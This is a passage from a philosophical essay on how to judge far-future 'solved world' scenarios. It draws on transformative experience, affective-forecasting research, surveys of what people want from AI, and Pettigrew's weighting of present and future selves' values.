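Other critics think Paul exaggerates how little we can know in advance. Cath, in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, argues that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees, so we may lack full knowledge of it and still know enough to assess it. Villiger's (2024) review of the debate, *Transformative Experience*, reports that several philosophers accept Paul's argument about becoming a vampire but not about becoming a parent, which resembles things most people have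 already done. For example, someone who has looked after a sick brother for a month knows something about broken sleep and being needed.

Paul is more sceptical. She asks us to imagine telling a Vietnam veteran that we know what the war was like because we have seen a graphic film about it. She is surely right that he would object. But someone who has only seen the film can still tell that being sent to the war would be bad, and that is enough for many evaluations.

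If knowledge of this kind comes in degrees, we probably know much more about some parts of a solved world than about others. Anyone who has recovered from flu has some idea of what being healthy all the time would be like. We know less about having no useful work, though people who have retired early can tell us something. A mind with new senses, or one that can switch off its own boredom, is much closer to the vampire case.

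### Predicting one's own feelings

Psychologists have tested how well people predict their own happiness, a skill they call affective forecasting. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert and four colleagues reported six studies of how people respond to bad events. One concerned tenure, the permanent post that American universities grant or refuse to junior professors after several years. The researchers asked professors awaiting a decision how happy they would be in the years after it, and compared these predictions with reports from former colleagues who had already been through it. Those still waiting expected a refusal to make them much less happy for years, but the professors who had been refused tenure were not reliably less happy than those who had received it.

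Gilbert and his colleagues attributed this to people overlooking their "psychological immune system", the ways they come to terms with bad news without noticing. One group made the predictions and another reported their feelings, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the groups. But later researchers have found similar errors for many other events.

If transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine, as Paul argues, people should be worse at predicting how happy they will be after them. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) tested this by combining the results of 84 earlier studies. In a typical study, one group predicts how happy they will be after an event and another group reports how happy they are afterward, both on a scale from 1 to 7 or 1 to 9. The paper compared studies of transformative events,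 such as a serious disease, with studies of ordinary ones, such as a football game. People overestimated the effect on their happiness in both sets of studies. The average error was about 0.7 standard deviations in one set, and the two sets differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

This finding challenges Paul's view but doesn't refute it. People are about equally bad at both kinds of prediction, which gives no reason to trust their judgment of transformative events. A happiness rating also leaves out much of what Paul means by subjective value. More importantly, other people had already been through every event in these studies, and those making predictions had grown up hearing about illness and parenthood. The comparison would have been a better guide to a solved world if everyone had been equally ignorant of what these events are like.

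Some of the error comes from how researchers ask their questions. They often ask people how they will feel after an election, then ask them afterwards how they feel in general. People may take the first question to be about the election and the second to be about their whole lives, including their jobs and children. When researchers in later experiments asked about feelings towards the event both times, people predicted the intensity of those feelings fairly accurately. A voter who expects to be furious about a defeat may well be right, even though she won't feel furious when she is busy with other things.

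In *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review for the Happier Lives Institute, Coleman argues that we underestimate the importance of problems that people don't get used to and that others find hard to imagine, particularly mental illness and chronic pain. If he is right, healthy people probably undervalue a future without those conditions. That future sounds less impressive than one with new senses, but the people who would benefit most from it know far more about what they would gain than people imagining new senses do.

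### Predicting one's own changes

*The End of History Illusion* (2013), by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants said how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. For example, 30-year-olds expected to change less by 40 than 40-year-olds said they had changed since 30.

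In one of the studies, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band play in ten years. Others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier play now. The first group were apparently willing to pay too much for the chance to indulge a taste they might not keep.

The older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed. The researchers checked this for personality by using a long-running American survey that had measured the same people about ten years apart. They found that actual change also exceeded what people predicted.

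A more serious problem is that predicting no change can be reasonable. Suppose the violinist is equally likely to become more or less sociable over the next ten years. If we ask her to rate how sociable she will be, her best guess is her current level, even if she is certain that she will change. Combining many such guesses would make it look as though people expect to stay the same, when they just don't know in which direction they will change.

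People may also know something about how personality usually develops. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 said they were more open and extraverted than they had been ten years earlier, but didn't expect either trait to change over the next ten. They may have been right about openness at least, even though their answers look like the illusion, because openness tends to rise until adolescence and then stay level until old age.

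We can avoid the problem of direction by asking people how much they will change, without asking how. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* asked people to rate their change over the past ten years or the next ten, from "not at all" to "very much". The size of the gap between past and future ratings depended on culture, which suggests that at least part of it comes from how people think about themselves rather than from a general limit on human foresight.

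In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various things change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants thought personality changed less than nearly everything else on the list. The researchers then examined long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries and found that average personality changed as much as life satisfaction, health and income did, and often more. The study shows that belief in a fixed personality is widespread, and people who hold it are likely to apply it to themselves. But the participants were judging people in general, so the study doesn't show that anyone misjudges their own future.

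### From ten years to a million

Together, these studies suggest that people tend to overestimate how strongly an event will affect them and underestimate how much they will change. The violinist may think she would always miss practising if a machine installed the skill overnight. She should probably be less sure of that, since people get used to most losses and their tastes change anyway.

People's difficulty in predicting their feelings five years ahead is a reason to doubt confident forecasts about a far stranger future. If ordinary ageing is hard to predict, deliberate changes to the brain are unlikely to be easier. But the studies don't show that people can know nothing about such a future, and they can't be used to estimate how large the errors would be. All the participants had ordinary human brains, and they had to look ahead a few decades at most.

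The errors might not even run in the same direction. People overestimate the effects of good and bad events partly because they adapt to them. In a plastic world they could turn adaptation off, so that the thousandth week of a new pleasure felt as good as the first. A present human who had read the research and lowered her estimate of that pleasure to allow for adaptation would then underestimate it.

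The experiments also test only whether people can predict how they will feel or what they will like. A professor who is wrong about how being denied tenure would affect her may still be right that the committee treated her unfairly. A mistaken forecast of happiness counts against a judgment only insofar as the judgment depends on that forecast.

### Witnesses and peak experiences

When we can't imagine a life, we can ask someone who is living it. Carel, Kidd and Pettigrew, quoted by Villiger, report that people with conditions ranging from paraplegia to cancer consistently rate their own well-being higher than healthy people do when they imagine having the condition. The patients have evidence that the healthy people lack, so we should give their reports more weight on how such a life feels.

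But even someone who has lived a certain life may not be able to compare it with the alternative. Paul and Healy observe that a parent who says she is happier than she would have been without her child may no longer be able to imagine life without him. They also cite evidence that parents with children at home report being less happy than people without children. This is a reason not to take her word for what other people should do, though she may still be right about herself.

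Becoming a vampire may itself cause the vampires' enthusiasm, just as a lobotomy may cause the patients' contentment. The vampires' testimony is still useful. If every vampire regretted the change, we would have a strong reason to refuse it, and if nearly all of them are pleased, we can at least rule out that they are miserable. Paul allows that very reliable evidence can sometimes settle the matter. According to Villiger, she accepts that a person can rationally and authentically refuse heroin because science shows that its long-term effects are bad, even without knowing what taking it is like.

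Carlsmith looks for evidence in the best moments of ordinary life, such as falling in love or being overwhelmed by music. People often say they hadn't known an experience could be that good. Such moments show that human life can be at least that good for a short time. Carlsmith thinks they also point towards much better experiences, since small differences in brain chemistry already make an enormous difference to how life feels, and nothing suggests our brains are close to the physical limit.

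The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second depends on what people value as well as on what brains can do. Carlsmith says that if he is wrong, it is most likely because human values are too small to make use of what is physically possible. Someone who loves a quiet evening with friends may not want it to be a thousand times more intense. We also can't infer from a wonderful hour that a lifetime of such hours would be wonderful, and if Orwell is right about contrast, it might not be.

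Even so, a person describing a peak experience has one advantage over the vampire because she is no longer in the state she is judging. She may remember the experience imperfectly, as Carlsmith concedes, but she can reconsider it with her ordinary concerns restored. If she still thinks a year later that it was among the best things that ever happened to her, we can't attribute her opinion to the state she was in at the time. People can give this kind of testimony about a month without work or a drug that wears off, but not about a permanent change to the mind.

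## Holding present human values fixed

A permanent change to a person's mind changes both her life and the values she judges it by. We can avoid this difficulty by choosing whose values to use before we describe any future, and keeping those values fixed throughout. We then judge every future by what people care about now, even if the people living in it care about something else.

### The procedure

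We first specify whose values we are holding fixed. "Present humans" could mean everyone alive today, the citizens of one country or a single person, and the answer may differ for each. Next we list what those people value for its own sake. This excludes money, since people want it for what it buys, but includes any views they hold about change, such as a wish to keep learning or a horror of being manipulated. We can then imagine worlds with new technology, new institutions and even new kinds of mind, but we judge every one against the same list.

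If *W* is the set of feasible futures, *w* is any one of them, and u_now(*w*) is the score that present values give it, the procedure is to

choose the *w* in *W* with the highest u_now(*w*).

Here *w* stands for a whole history, including who lives in it, what they value and how they came to value it. Two futures could look identical in the year 3000 and still deserve different scores, because people chose their new tastes in one, while in the other a government drugged the water supply to change them. Which futures count as feasible depends on why we are asking. A reader of Bostrom can include any future that the mature technology he describes would permit, whereas a planning committee should include only futures that somebody could bring about. Nobody can search all of *W*, so in practice we compare a few futures that we can describe.

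If we hold present human values fixed, the question about a million years from now becomes "Which of these futures would be best by what we care about today?" This is much easier to work on because the people whose values we need are alive and we can ask them. An answer could also change what a group with power over the future decides to do. The question leaves out what future people would say about their own lives, except where present people care about that.

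### Judges and inhabitants

Holding values fixed means fixing the values of the person judging a future, while the values of the people living in it can still change. The violinist can therefore consider a future in which nobody cares about music and say how good or bad she finds it. If we fixed the inhabitants' values, *W* would contain only futures in which people still love music, and she would never score the others.

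Holding values fixed is a way of making comparisons. To find out whether a teacher earned more in 1980 than she does today, an economist first converts both salaries into the prices of a single year. The conversion isn't meant to stop prices from rising, and holding values fixed isn't meant to stop values from changing.

In the Arena Magazine review, Ginevra Davis calls it a fantasy that humans with our biology and desires would rule over a solved universe, and asks which world Bostrom is writing about. She has a point if he means to hold the inhabitants' values fixed, since people who could redesign themselves would have little reason to stay as they are. If he holds fixed only the values used to judge the world, he can write about any world, including one where nobody resembles us. Bostrom seems to move between these two approaches, which may be why his reviewers disagree about what he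 was trying to do.

Judging other people's lives by our own values can also seem arrogant. In a footnote that Peter McCluskey quotes in his review on Bayesian Investor, Bostrom imagines an advanced civilization that arrives on Earth and wants above all to preserve its natural variety, including its death squads. The visitors would think it a tragedy if healthy people living in peace replaced that variety. Bostrom calls this attitude appallingly callous, and he uses the example to criticize people who feel the same way about predators in the wild.

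The visitors' callousness comes from what they value, not from holding their values fixed and applying them to us. They prize variety and don't care how we fare. Most present humans care how other people fare, and would rate a future much lower if everyone in it were miserable. The inhabitants' feelings therefore affect u_now(*w*) as facts about *w*, and count for as much as present people think they should.

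### Two invented futures

In Future A, people much like us live without disease or want. In Future B, people have reshaped their minds and tastes. Suppose that we could ask three groups to score both futures out of 100, with these results:

| Who is judging | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Present people | 80 | 50 |
| People in A | 70 | 40 |
| People in B | 30 | 90 |

By present values, A scores 80 and B scores 50. The people in A also prefer their own world, though they think less highly of it than we do, perhaps because they have never been ill. The people in B love their world and would hate to live in A.

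If we instead ask each population how good its own world is, B scores 90 and A scores 70. Letting people speak for themselves seems more respectful, but it means that different people judge each world, and we have no reason to think that a 90 from someone in B represents more of anything than a 70 from someone in A. The method also favours whichever world contains the people who are easiest to please. If engineers in a Future C altered everyone to be overjoyed by sitting in a grey room, its inhabitants would give it 100, and it would rank above both A and B. Anyone who thinks that C would be a disaster should hesitate to prefer B to A merely because B's inhabitants give their own world a higher score.

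The people in B may still have noticed something we have missed. We can tell from their 90 that they aren't miserable, so if we gave B a low score because we expected misery, we should raise it. But we would be correcting a mistake about what B is like, while still judging it by present values.

Now suppose we find that our list of present people's values was incomplete. Besides health, comfort and company, they care about having grown freely into new values, and they think this is worth another 40 points for B. Nobody in A has changed in this way, so A stays at 80 while B rises to 90 and ranks higher. We are still judging by present people's values, not those of B's inhabitants, because present people held this value all along and we had failed to count it.

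Fixing values in an analysis doesn't stop people's values from changing. It can even lead us to recommend a future in which hardly anyone shares the values we used to choose it. For example, a mother may judge her son's life entirely by her own values, but if one of them is that he should make up his own mind, she can be pleased with how he turned out even though he votes for a party she dislikes.

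Some present people want much more change than that. Davis ends her review by saying that she wants to become posthuman and find out what humans are missing, even if it means the end of us, so 40 points might be too few for her.

This move is easy to misuse, since we could make any future win by claiming that present people secretly value whatever it contains. We therefore need evidence from other cases before giving B the 40 points. We could ask the same people whether they would be glad if their great-grandchildren freely came to enjoy cruelty. If they wouldn't, then they value free growth only within certain limits, and B gets the 40 points only if its new tastes fall within them. B would also lose the points, and A would again win by 80 to 50, if a company had designed those tastes to sell things.

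### More capable creatures

Hanson says on Overcoming Bias that he finds it hard to care about Bostrom's question and would rather know what far more capable creatures will do. If such creatures exist, they will probably have far more influence than we do over what happens, and a forecaster who ignored them would get almost everything wrong. But we can reasonably hope for things we have no power over. An old man with a few months to live can hope that the coming century is peaceful, and he may be right about what would make it good.

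Hanson also doubts that creatures like us could stay rich, peaceful and in control for long in a world full of more capable ones. A commenter on Overcoming Bias goes further, arguing that every creature in a stable ecosystem either contributes something or is a parasite. The commenter asks what humans would contribute once machines produced everything. Another replies that humans are already apex predators, which consume other species without producing much for them.

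Whoever is right, these doubts concern which futures belong in *W*, and they still matter when the question is evaluative. If Hanson is right, A may be impossible to sustain. We would then have to remove it from *W* and might end up choosing B, at its original 50 points, as the best option left. A would still have been the better future by present values, and knowing this would be useful, because people who knew what they stood to lose might find a way to keep it.

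More capable creatures may matter more morally because they can enjoy or achieve more. That would affect what is best from an impartial point of view, but some futures could still be good for present humans in particular.

### Values will change

Hanson's second objection is that nobody in the distant future will have values like Bostrom's, even at our level of ability. He mentions people in the Soviet Union who reportedly hoped to find aliens because they assumed such intelligent beings must be communists. He thinks many futurists make the same mistake when they imagine very advanced technology alongside social attitudes that were rare even a few centuries ago.

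This is a very strong objection to a forecast. The Soviet enthusiast went wrong by assuming that the aliens would agree with him. If he had said only that a galaxy full of communists would be good, he might still have been wrong, but not because aliens are unlikely to be communists. Likewise, a person who scores futures by present values isn't predicting that anyone will still hold them.

People disagree about how much values have changed so far. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases two long conversations about this. Hanson recorded them while arguing that fear of AI is largely fear of change. In one, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that people's instrumental values change a great deal while a core of deeper ones, such as enjoying one's experiences, stays much the same. Hanson replies that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do.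 In the other, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock of our world and find a lot of good in it, and might on reflection even approve of the end of slavery. Hanson thinks the Greek would mind that we neglect the gods, answer back to our elders and put romance before duty to the family.

When Hanson and Mowshowitz argue about the ancient Greek, they hold his values fixed and use them to judge the present. They disagree about his verdict, but neither thinks the question is senseless just because values have changed since his time. Mowshowitz also uses this method with his own values. He says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy settled by people who had the values of China in 2000 BC, although he doesn't share those values.

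McCluskey raises a more personal version of this doubt in the Bayesian Investor review, where he writes that if he lives for millions of years, he expects to feel very differently about having a purpose to guide his life. His present values can take account of this change, though it may seem odd to judge his future by feelings he will have lost. He doesn't seem troubled by the prospect, and if he isn't, a future in which he stops caring about purpose scores little or no lower by his present values. The same future would score lower for someone who is appalled at the thought of becoming indifferent to purpose. Whether McCluskey's later feelings should also count in their own right is a separate question.

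### What exactly we are holding fixed

McCluskey also thinks Bostrom is too concerned with satisfying the values of the people who currently debate utopia and AI. He says that most of these values are adaptations to recent conditions, and that human culture is nowhere near a stable form that would satisfy most people. This objection is harder to answer because it casts doubt on the list itself.

A farmer who grew up in a village where idle families went hungry might admire hard work. If he admires it only because it keeps people fed, it doesn't belong on his list of values, and he should be happy to see it disappear from a world where food is free. It does belong there if he would still admire it when nobody could starve, even though he learned to admire it because of hunger. Parents' love for their children also comes from what helped our ancestors survive, and few people love their children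 less when they learn this. Where a value came from doesn't by itself show that the value is mistaken. But it is a good reason to check whether we would still hold the value once the original conditions were gone, and some things that people now put on their lists would probably fail that check.

Holding present values fixed doesn't require believing that one's own culture has found the one true moral system, though McCluskey suspects that some critics of utopia believe this. A medieval peasant could have followed the same procedure with her own values and reached a different answer, and each answer would correctly state what is best by the values used.

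In the conversation with Grace, Hanson finds another problem with the list. As Lantz tells it, Hanson asks her to imagine someone who likes a particular song. That person might not mind if the song vanished, as long as people still listened to hip hop. Hip hop could vanish as long as there was still music, and perhaps even music could vanish if people enjoyed something else that was complex, difficult and open to skill. Hanson says we have no principle for deciding where to stop. The score we give a future without music therefore depends on how broadly we describe what people value, and can range from a terrible loss to no loss at all.

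Grace replies that whatever we do value gives us a reason to preserve it. For example, she says she enjoys broccoli and wouldn't mind coming to enjoy other foods, but she would mind losing the pleasure of eating food she likes. This suggests that we can fill in the list by asking, at each level, whether a loss would matter to us if everything more general survived. Most people care about several levels at once, so we don't have to choose one. The violinist might put 5 points on the violin, another 20 on music of any kind and another 40 on having something difficult and beautiful to be good at. A future that replaced music with an entirely new art would then lose 25 of those 65 points.

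For a present person trying to fill in the scores, this seems to me Hanson's strongest objection to the method. We learn what people value largely from what they choose, so our estimates are precise only for choices close to those they have made. Hanson finds that he has no strong intuitions about choices far from any he has faced. Turning the question into an evaluative one doesn't make those intuitions any stronger.

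We can at least avoid pretending to know more than we do by giving a range of scores. A resembles our own world, so present people might put it between 75 and 85. B is much stranger, and they might put it anywhere from 30 to 70. A still wins, because even the best score for B is below the worst score for A. But if B earns the extra 40 points for free growth, its range becomes 70 to 110, which overlaps with A's, and we can no longer say which is better. (The scores can go above 100, since the scale is only a convenience.)

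Someone who can't say what she fundamentally values can still make some judgments about the future. Hanson presses Grace on whether people want profits so that they'll be liked or want to be liked so that they'll make profits, and Grace agrees that we often don't know. But she is sure that a world where the only thing that happened was a number in a ledger getting bigger would lack whatever she cares about.

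### Whose present values

Hanson's third objection in his Overcoming Bias review is that Bostrom wrote his book for people like himself, leftist academics in rich Western societies. He argues that people from other cultures or from the past would find much less in it about how to get what they want. Hanson notes that Bostrom says little about honour, the pleasure of hearing conquered enemies lament, or having as many descendants as there are stars in the sky.

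We can't answer this objection by saying that the question is evaluative. If a committee fills in the list with what its own members care about and calls the result "present human values", it has made a mistake that later care can't fix. But this is an objection to using the values of too few people, not to holding values fixed, and the obvious remedy is to ask more people. One of Hanson's readers would have preferred a book by twenty people from different fields to one by a single author.

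Asking more people may reveal that there is no single u_now. Suppose that 60% of present people give A 80 points and B 50, while the other 40% give A 40 points and B 95. If they vote, A wins by 60% to 40%. If we average their scores, A gets

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64

and B gets

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 95 = 68,

so B wins. The minority cares more about the difference than the majority does, and we have to decide whether this should count. Averaging also assumes that a point means the same to everyone. This is a milder form of the problem we had with the people in A and B, although we know a good deal more about our neighbours than about them.

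Disagreement matters less when people can have different things in the same world. If one woman wants endless excitement and her brother wants a quiet garden, a rich society can provide both. It can't satisfy a man who wants to conquer his neighbours without subjecting them to his rule. A wish for innumerable descendants causes no trouble while there is plenty of room, but those descendants could later use up everyone else's share.

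### How much of a good thing people want

Designers of utopias tend to assume that if happiness or health is good, people would choose as much of it as they could get. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* by asking people to choose their ideal level of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, longevity and intelligence, supposing they could have any level they wanted. The two studies had 2,392 and 6,239 participants.

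The answers depended partly on culture. The researchers had predicted more moderate ideals in what they call holistic cultures, where people emphasize context, change and the coexistence of opposites. People in those cultures did aspire to less of all seven things for themselves, including IQ and length of life. When the researchers asked about ideals for society, the difference between cultures disappeared.

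The finding about society is encouraging for anyone who hopes to write a single list, because people who want different amounts of pleasure for themselves may still want similar things for everyone. But participants in the studies answered questions about one quality at a time, and people who agree that freedom and health are good may disagree about which to give up when they conflict.

The finding about personal ideals should make us suspicious of high scores for futures that offer more of everything. Someone who thinks a good life includes some sorrow wouldn't see constant joy as an improvement, and she may hold this view even if she believes constant joy is possible.

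Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, using data on how satisfied people in 61 countries would ideally like to be with their lives. Psychologists use "WEIRD" to describe Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, where most of their research participants come from. Wanting to be as satisfied as possible was characteristic of these societies. Krys and colleagues argue that happiness is only one part of what people mean by a good life, and that others may care as much or more about meaning, harmony or spirituality.

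They also suggest a cause. North-western Europe has an unusually mild climate, thanks partly to the Gulf Stream, and they think that people who faced fewer threats to their survival were freer to make happiness a goal. This is speculative, but it is the kind of adaptation to circumstances that McCluskey has in mind. If it is right, life in a solved world, which would be easier than life has ever been anywhere, might lead many more people to want as much happiness as possible. That would be a prediction about the inhabitants' values, and a Japanese pensioner who is content with moderate happiness would have no reason to score that world differently today because of it.

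Religion may matter as well. *A Cross-cultural Study On the Association Between Societal Conditions and the Idealization of Happiness* (Lou, Haas and colleagues, 2025) measured how much happiness 11,170 people in 43 countries regarded as ideal, and compared the national results with 18 features of each society. The most consistent pattern was that people in more religious cultures idealized happiness less. Because the study compares countries, it doesn't show that religious individuals want less happiness than their secular neighbours. Several of the researchers also worked on the study by Krys and colleagues, so the two papers are not entirely independent evidence.

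Moderate ideals also appear in cultures closer to home. Fight Aging!'s *Surveying Views on Enhancement Technologies, such as Longevity Therapies* (2016) cites a 2013 Pew Research Center finding that 56% of American adults would not want to live to at least 120. The website's author, who favours longer lives, expects people to behave differently once treatments exist. He may be right, but their reasons for saying no matter more here. If they pictured forty extra years in a nursing home, they misunderstood what the treatment would offer, and they might value a long healthy life very highly. If they think a life should have a natural end, their answer is evidence about their values.

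### What people say they want

Recent surveys come closer to asking people about whole futures. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to imagine that AI did most tasks, and to choose between two societies. One guaranteed everyone a job with shorter hours and better conditions. The other guaranteed everyone an income, and work was no longer central to life. The society with jobs was the choice of 52% of respondents, and 39% chose the one with a guaranteed income.

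Those who chose jobs talked about identity, purpose and social connection, while those who chose an income said that people could do meaningful things without having to work to survive. Both groups want a meaningful life but disagree about which society would provide it, which is partly a question of fact. If we listed "a job" as a present value because 52% chose it, we would be listing a means to a meaningful life.

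They also differed over what people do when they don't have to work. Only 10% of Buddhist participants agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and decadence, compared with 75% of participants in Indonesia. McCluskey complains that Bostrom only briefly mentions Eastern traditions that discourage attachment to purpose, and these figures suggest that this is a serious shortcoming. Someone who never thought that people need to be busy would find a solved world much less threatening.

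Only 26.6% of the survey's participants said that their present job was a good one by their own definition, but 66.8% said that it made a meaningful contribution to the world. Many people evidently value contributing even when they don't much like the work. In a solved world, a guaranteed job would contribute nothing that machines couldn't do better, so it might provide company and a routine without the contribution that made work feel worthwhile. The survey's organizers didn't ask about that possibility. They also warn that their sample wasn't nationally representative, since they recruited participants online and 67% of them were under 35.

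Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, ran a much larger study. In December 2025 it invited its users to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and then what they hoped this would make possible. Many people who first asked for help with their e-mail turned out to want more time with their families. The second question would help anyone compiling a list of present values get from what people want as a means to what they want for its own sake.

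About a third of the wishes were for more time, money or mental space, which a solved world would provide at once. About a quarter were for better and more fulfilling work, which would be hard to provide there if people want their work to be useful. Roughly a fifth were about learning, healing or growing as a person. Most people in this last group probably want to become better by standards they already hold rather than grow into new ones, so their wishes are weak support for the 40 points for Future B.

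These figures describe people who already use Claude and like it enough to keep using it, and Claude sorted the answers into categories. The interviews were also about what AI could do for the interviewee, usually in the near future. Other large surveys are even further from our question. The UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covers 21 countries that represent 63% of the world's population, but its questions were about how people see the effects of AI, not which future they would choose.

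*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses a survey in which people described in their own words how an AI model should behave. Their replies were brief, averaging 40 words, and the paper treats them as whatever was uppermost in people's minds, which may depend on what they had recently seen in the news. If people answer this way about a product they can try for themselves, they are unlikely to have settled views about Future B.

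Two posts by people interested in the long-term future propose surveys that would help more. *Call for submissions choice of futures survey questions* describes a plan for a single questionnaire covering many competing goals and risks, to see how people trade them off. *Preferences for the long-term future [an abandoned research idea]* recommends surveying large representative samples in several countries and giving participants different descriptions and arguments, to test how easily their answers change. Its author worries that the far future may be too unfamiliar for people to have informative preferences about it.

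For Futures A and B, such a survey would have to ask how much health and comfort people would give up so that their descendants could freely become different from them. It would also have to word the question differently for different groups. B leads A by only 10 points when free growth is worth 40, so if a change of wording lowered that value to 25, A would win.

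## Choosing whose values count if values will change

Even a perfect survey would measure only what people value today. Someone living in Future B could fairly ask why strangers who died centuries earlier should decide how good her world is. We used present values because we wanted to know what would be good for people alive now, and those values are the natural place to start for that purpose. But we could have chosen other standards.

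### The values of the people who live there

Few of us would let a medieval peasant decide how good our lives are, because we know what our lives are like and have to live them. The people in B could give the same reasons for not letting us judge theirs. The problem with relying on their judgment instead is that a world can shape the values its inhabitants use to judge it.

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster discussed this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He stops wanting them because he can't have them, not because he has learned anything about them, and he doesn't notice the reason. Elster called such a want an adaptive preference. He distinguished it from what he called character planning, in which someone deliberately learns to want what she can get, as a woman who is losing her hearing might set out to love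 painting. He was arguing against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since on that view the fox loses nothing by going without grapes.

Elster also offered a test. If someone is free to do something and free not to do it, necessity can't explain why she wants to do it. We could put a ladder beside the vine and see whether the fox climbs it. Similarly, we could offer the people in B a life like the one in A, along with tastes suited to it, and see how many accept. The test is good at detecting ordinary resignation, but it could fail if engineers had designed people to love B, because they could also have removed any wish to leave.

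The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many of these preferences are rational, as long as the person endorses them on reflection. A man who grows to love the small town he couldn't afford to leave hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Bruckner's view seems right about this man, but it doesn't help with B, because anyone who can install a taste can also install the endorsement of it.

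This standard ranked the grey room above both A and B, and it can also make altering people look like good value for money. Suppose a government can raise satisfaction with housing by ten points, either by building better homes for a trillion dollars or by altering people's tastes for a billion. The results are equally good by the values people would have afterwards, so under this standard the government should choose the cheaper option and alter their tastes. By the same reasoning, it should look for other tastes that are expensive to satisfy and remove those too.

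Later approval can mislead us even if nobody is trying to manipulate anyone. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She would much rather wait. But if she doesn't, she will probably love the child she has so much that she wouldn't exchange him for the healthy one she would have had. She would be glad of her decision, but that is a poor reason to make it.

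The opposite can happen too. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, is thinking of writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would find the book disappointing and wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had. If we judged whole futures by the values people would hold in them, we would have to mark down a world that taught its people to expect more of themselves.

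A partial remedy is to ask people beforehand as well. Governments sometimes "nudge" citizens towards a choice without forcing them, and Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects approve of it by their own standards. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses Paul and Sunstein's objection that a nudge can cause people to approve of it, much as becoming a vampire might make someone approve of being one. Approval both before and after the nudge is much better evidence, but people will often approve at only one of those times.

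### Giving every self a share

Pettigrew spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he cared about. As he explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he came to think that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values and decide on behalf of them all.

He treats beliefs and values differently. Someone who decides for a group can use her own best estimate of the facts, and nobody has grounds for complaint if she has taken everyone's evidence into account. But the others could complain if she considered only her own tastes. Pettigrew therefore uses the chooser's present beliefs and averages the values of her past, present and future selves. For each way that things could turn out, the score is

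*U* = *α*₁*U*₁ + *α*₂*U*₂ + … + *αₙUₙ*,

where *U*₁ is how much the first self values that outcome, *α*₁ is the weight she gets, and the weights add up to 1. The chooser then works out the expected score of each option, using her present probabilities, and picks the highest.

Suppose Aneri has to choose between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her now because it leaves little room for self-direction. But she expects the job to make her more conformist, and she would then like police work very slightly more than she would now like conservation. If we judge each job by the values of the person who would be doing it, police work comes out slightly ahead. If we give her present values even modest weight, conservation comes out ahead. This seems a better result, since joining the police would mean giving up a job that suits her so that her future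 self could have one that suits her only slightly better.

Pettigrew's theory is about the selves of one person, but we can extend it to present people and their descendants. Let present values have weight *p*, and let the inhabitants of each future have the remaining 1 − *p*. Present people scored A at 80 and B at 50, while the inhabitants gave their own worlds 70 and 90. The weighted scores are

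A: 80*p* + 70(1 − *p*) = 70 + 10*p*

B: 50*p* + 90(1 − *p*) = 90 − 40*p*.

A scores higher than B if 70 + 10*p* is more than 90 − 40*p*, which is true when *p* is above 0.4. So a person who gives present values half the weight should choose A, and a person who gives them a third should choose B.

But perhaps people in B use larger numbers than we do for the same strength of feeling. If we halve their scale, their 90 becomes 45 and B's score becomes 45 + 5*p*, so A scores higher whatever *p* is. Shrinking their scale by a quarter would be enough. If we doubled it instead, B would score 180 − 130*p*, and A would score higher only when *p* was above about 0.79. We can't say which future is better without knowing how to compare a point on their scale with a point on ours.

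Economists can measure how strongly one person wants different things by asking which gambles she would accept. Suppose we give 0 to the outcome she likes least and 100 to her favourite. If she thinks a quiet life is exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of her favourite outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the quiet life gets 70. But the 0 and the 100 are arbitrary, like the zero on the Celsius scale. Scoring her from 0 to 50 would describe her preferences equally well and predict the same choices, but it would halve her weight when we add her scores to someone else's.

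One proposal is to assume that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad and everyone's best is equally good. Pettigrew rejects this using the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more and more horrible things. Each new horror becomes the bottom of his scale, so his score for a lemon ice cream rises even though he likes it no more. The same problem would arise in B if its people could imagine ecstasies that we can't. Their scores for ordinary pleasures would fall even if they liked those pleasures as much as we do.

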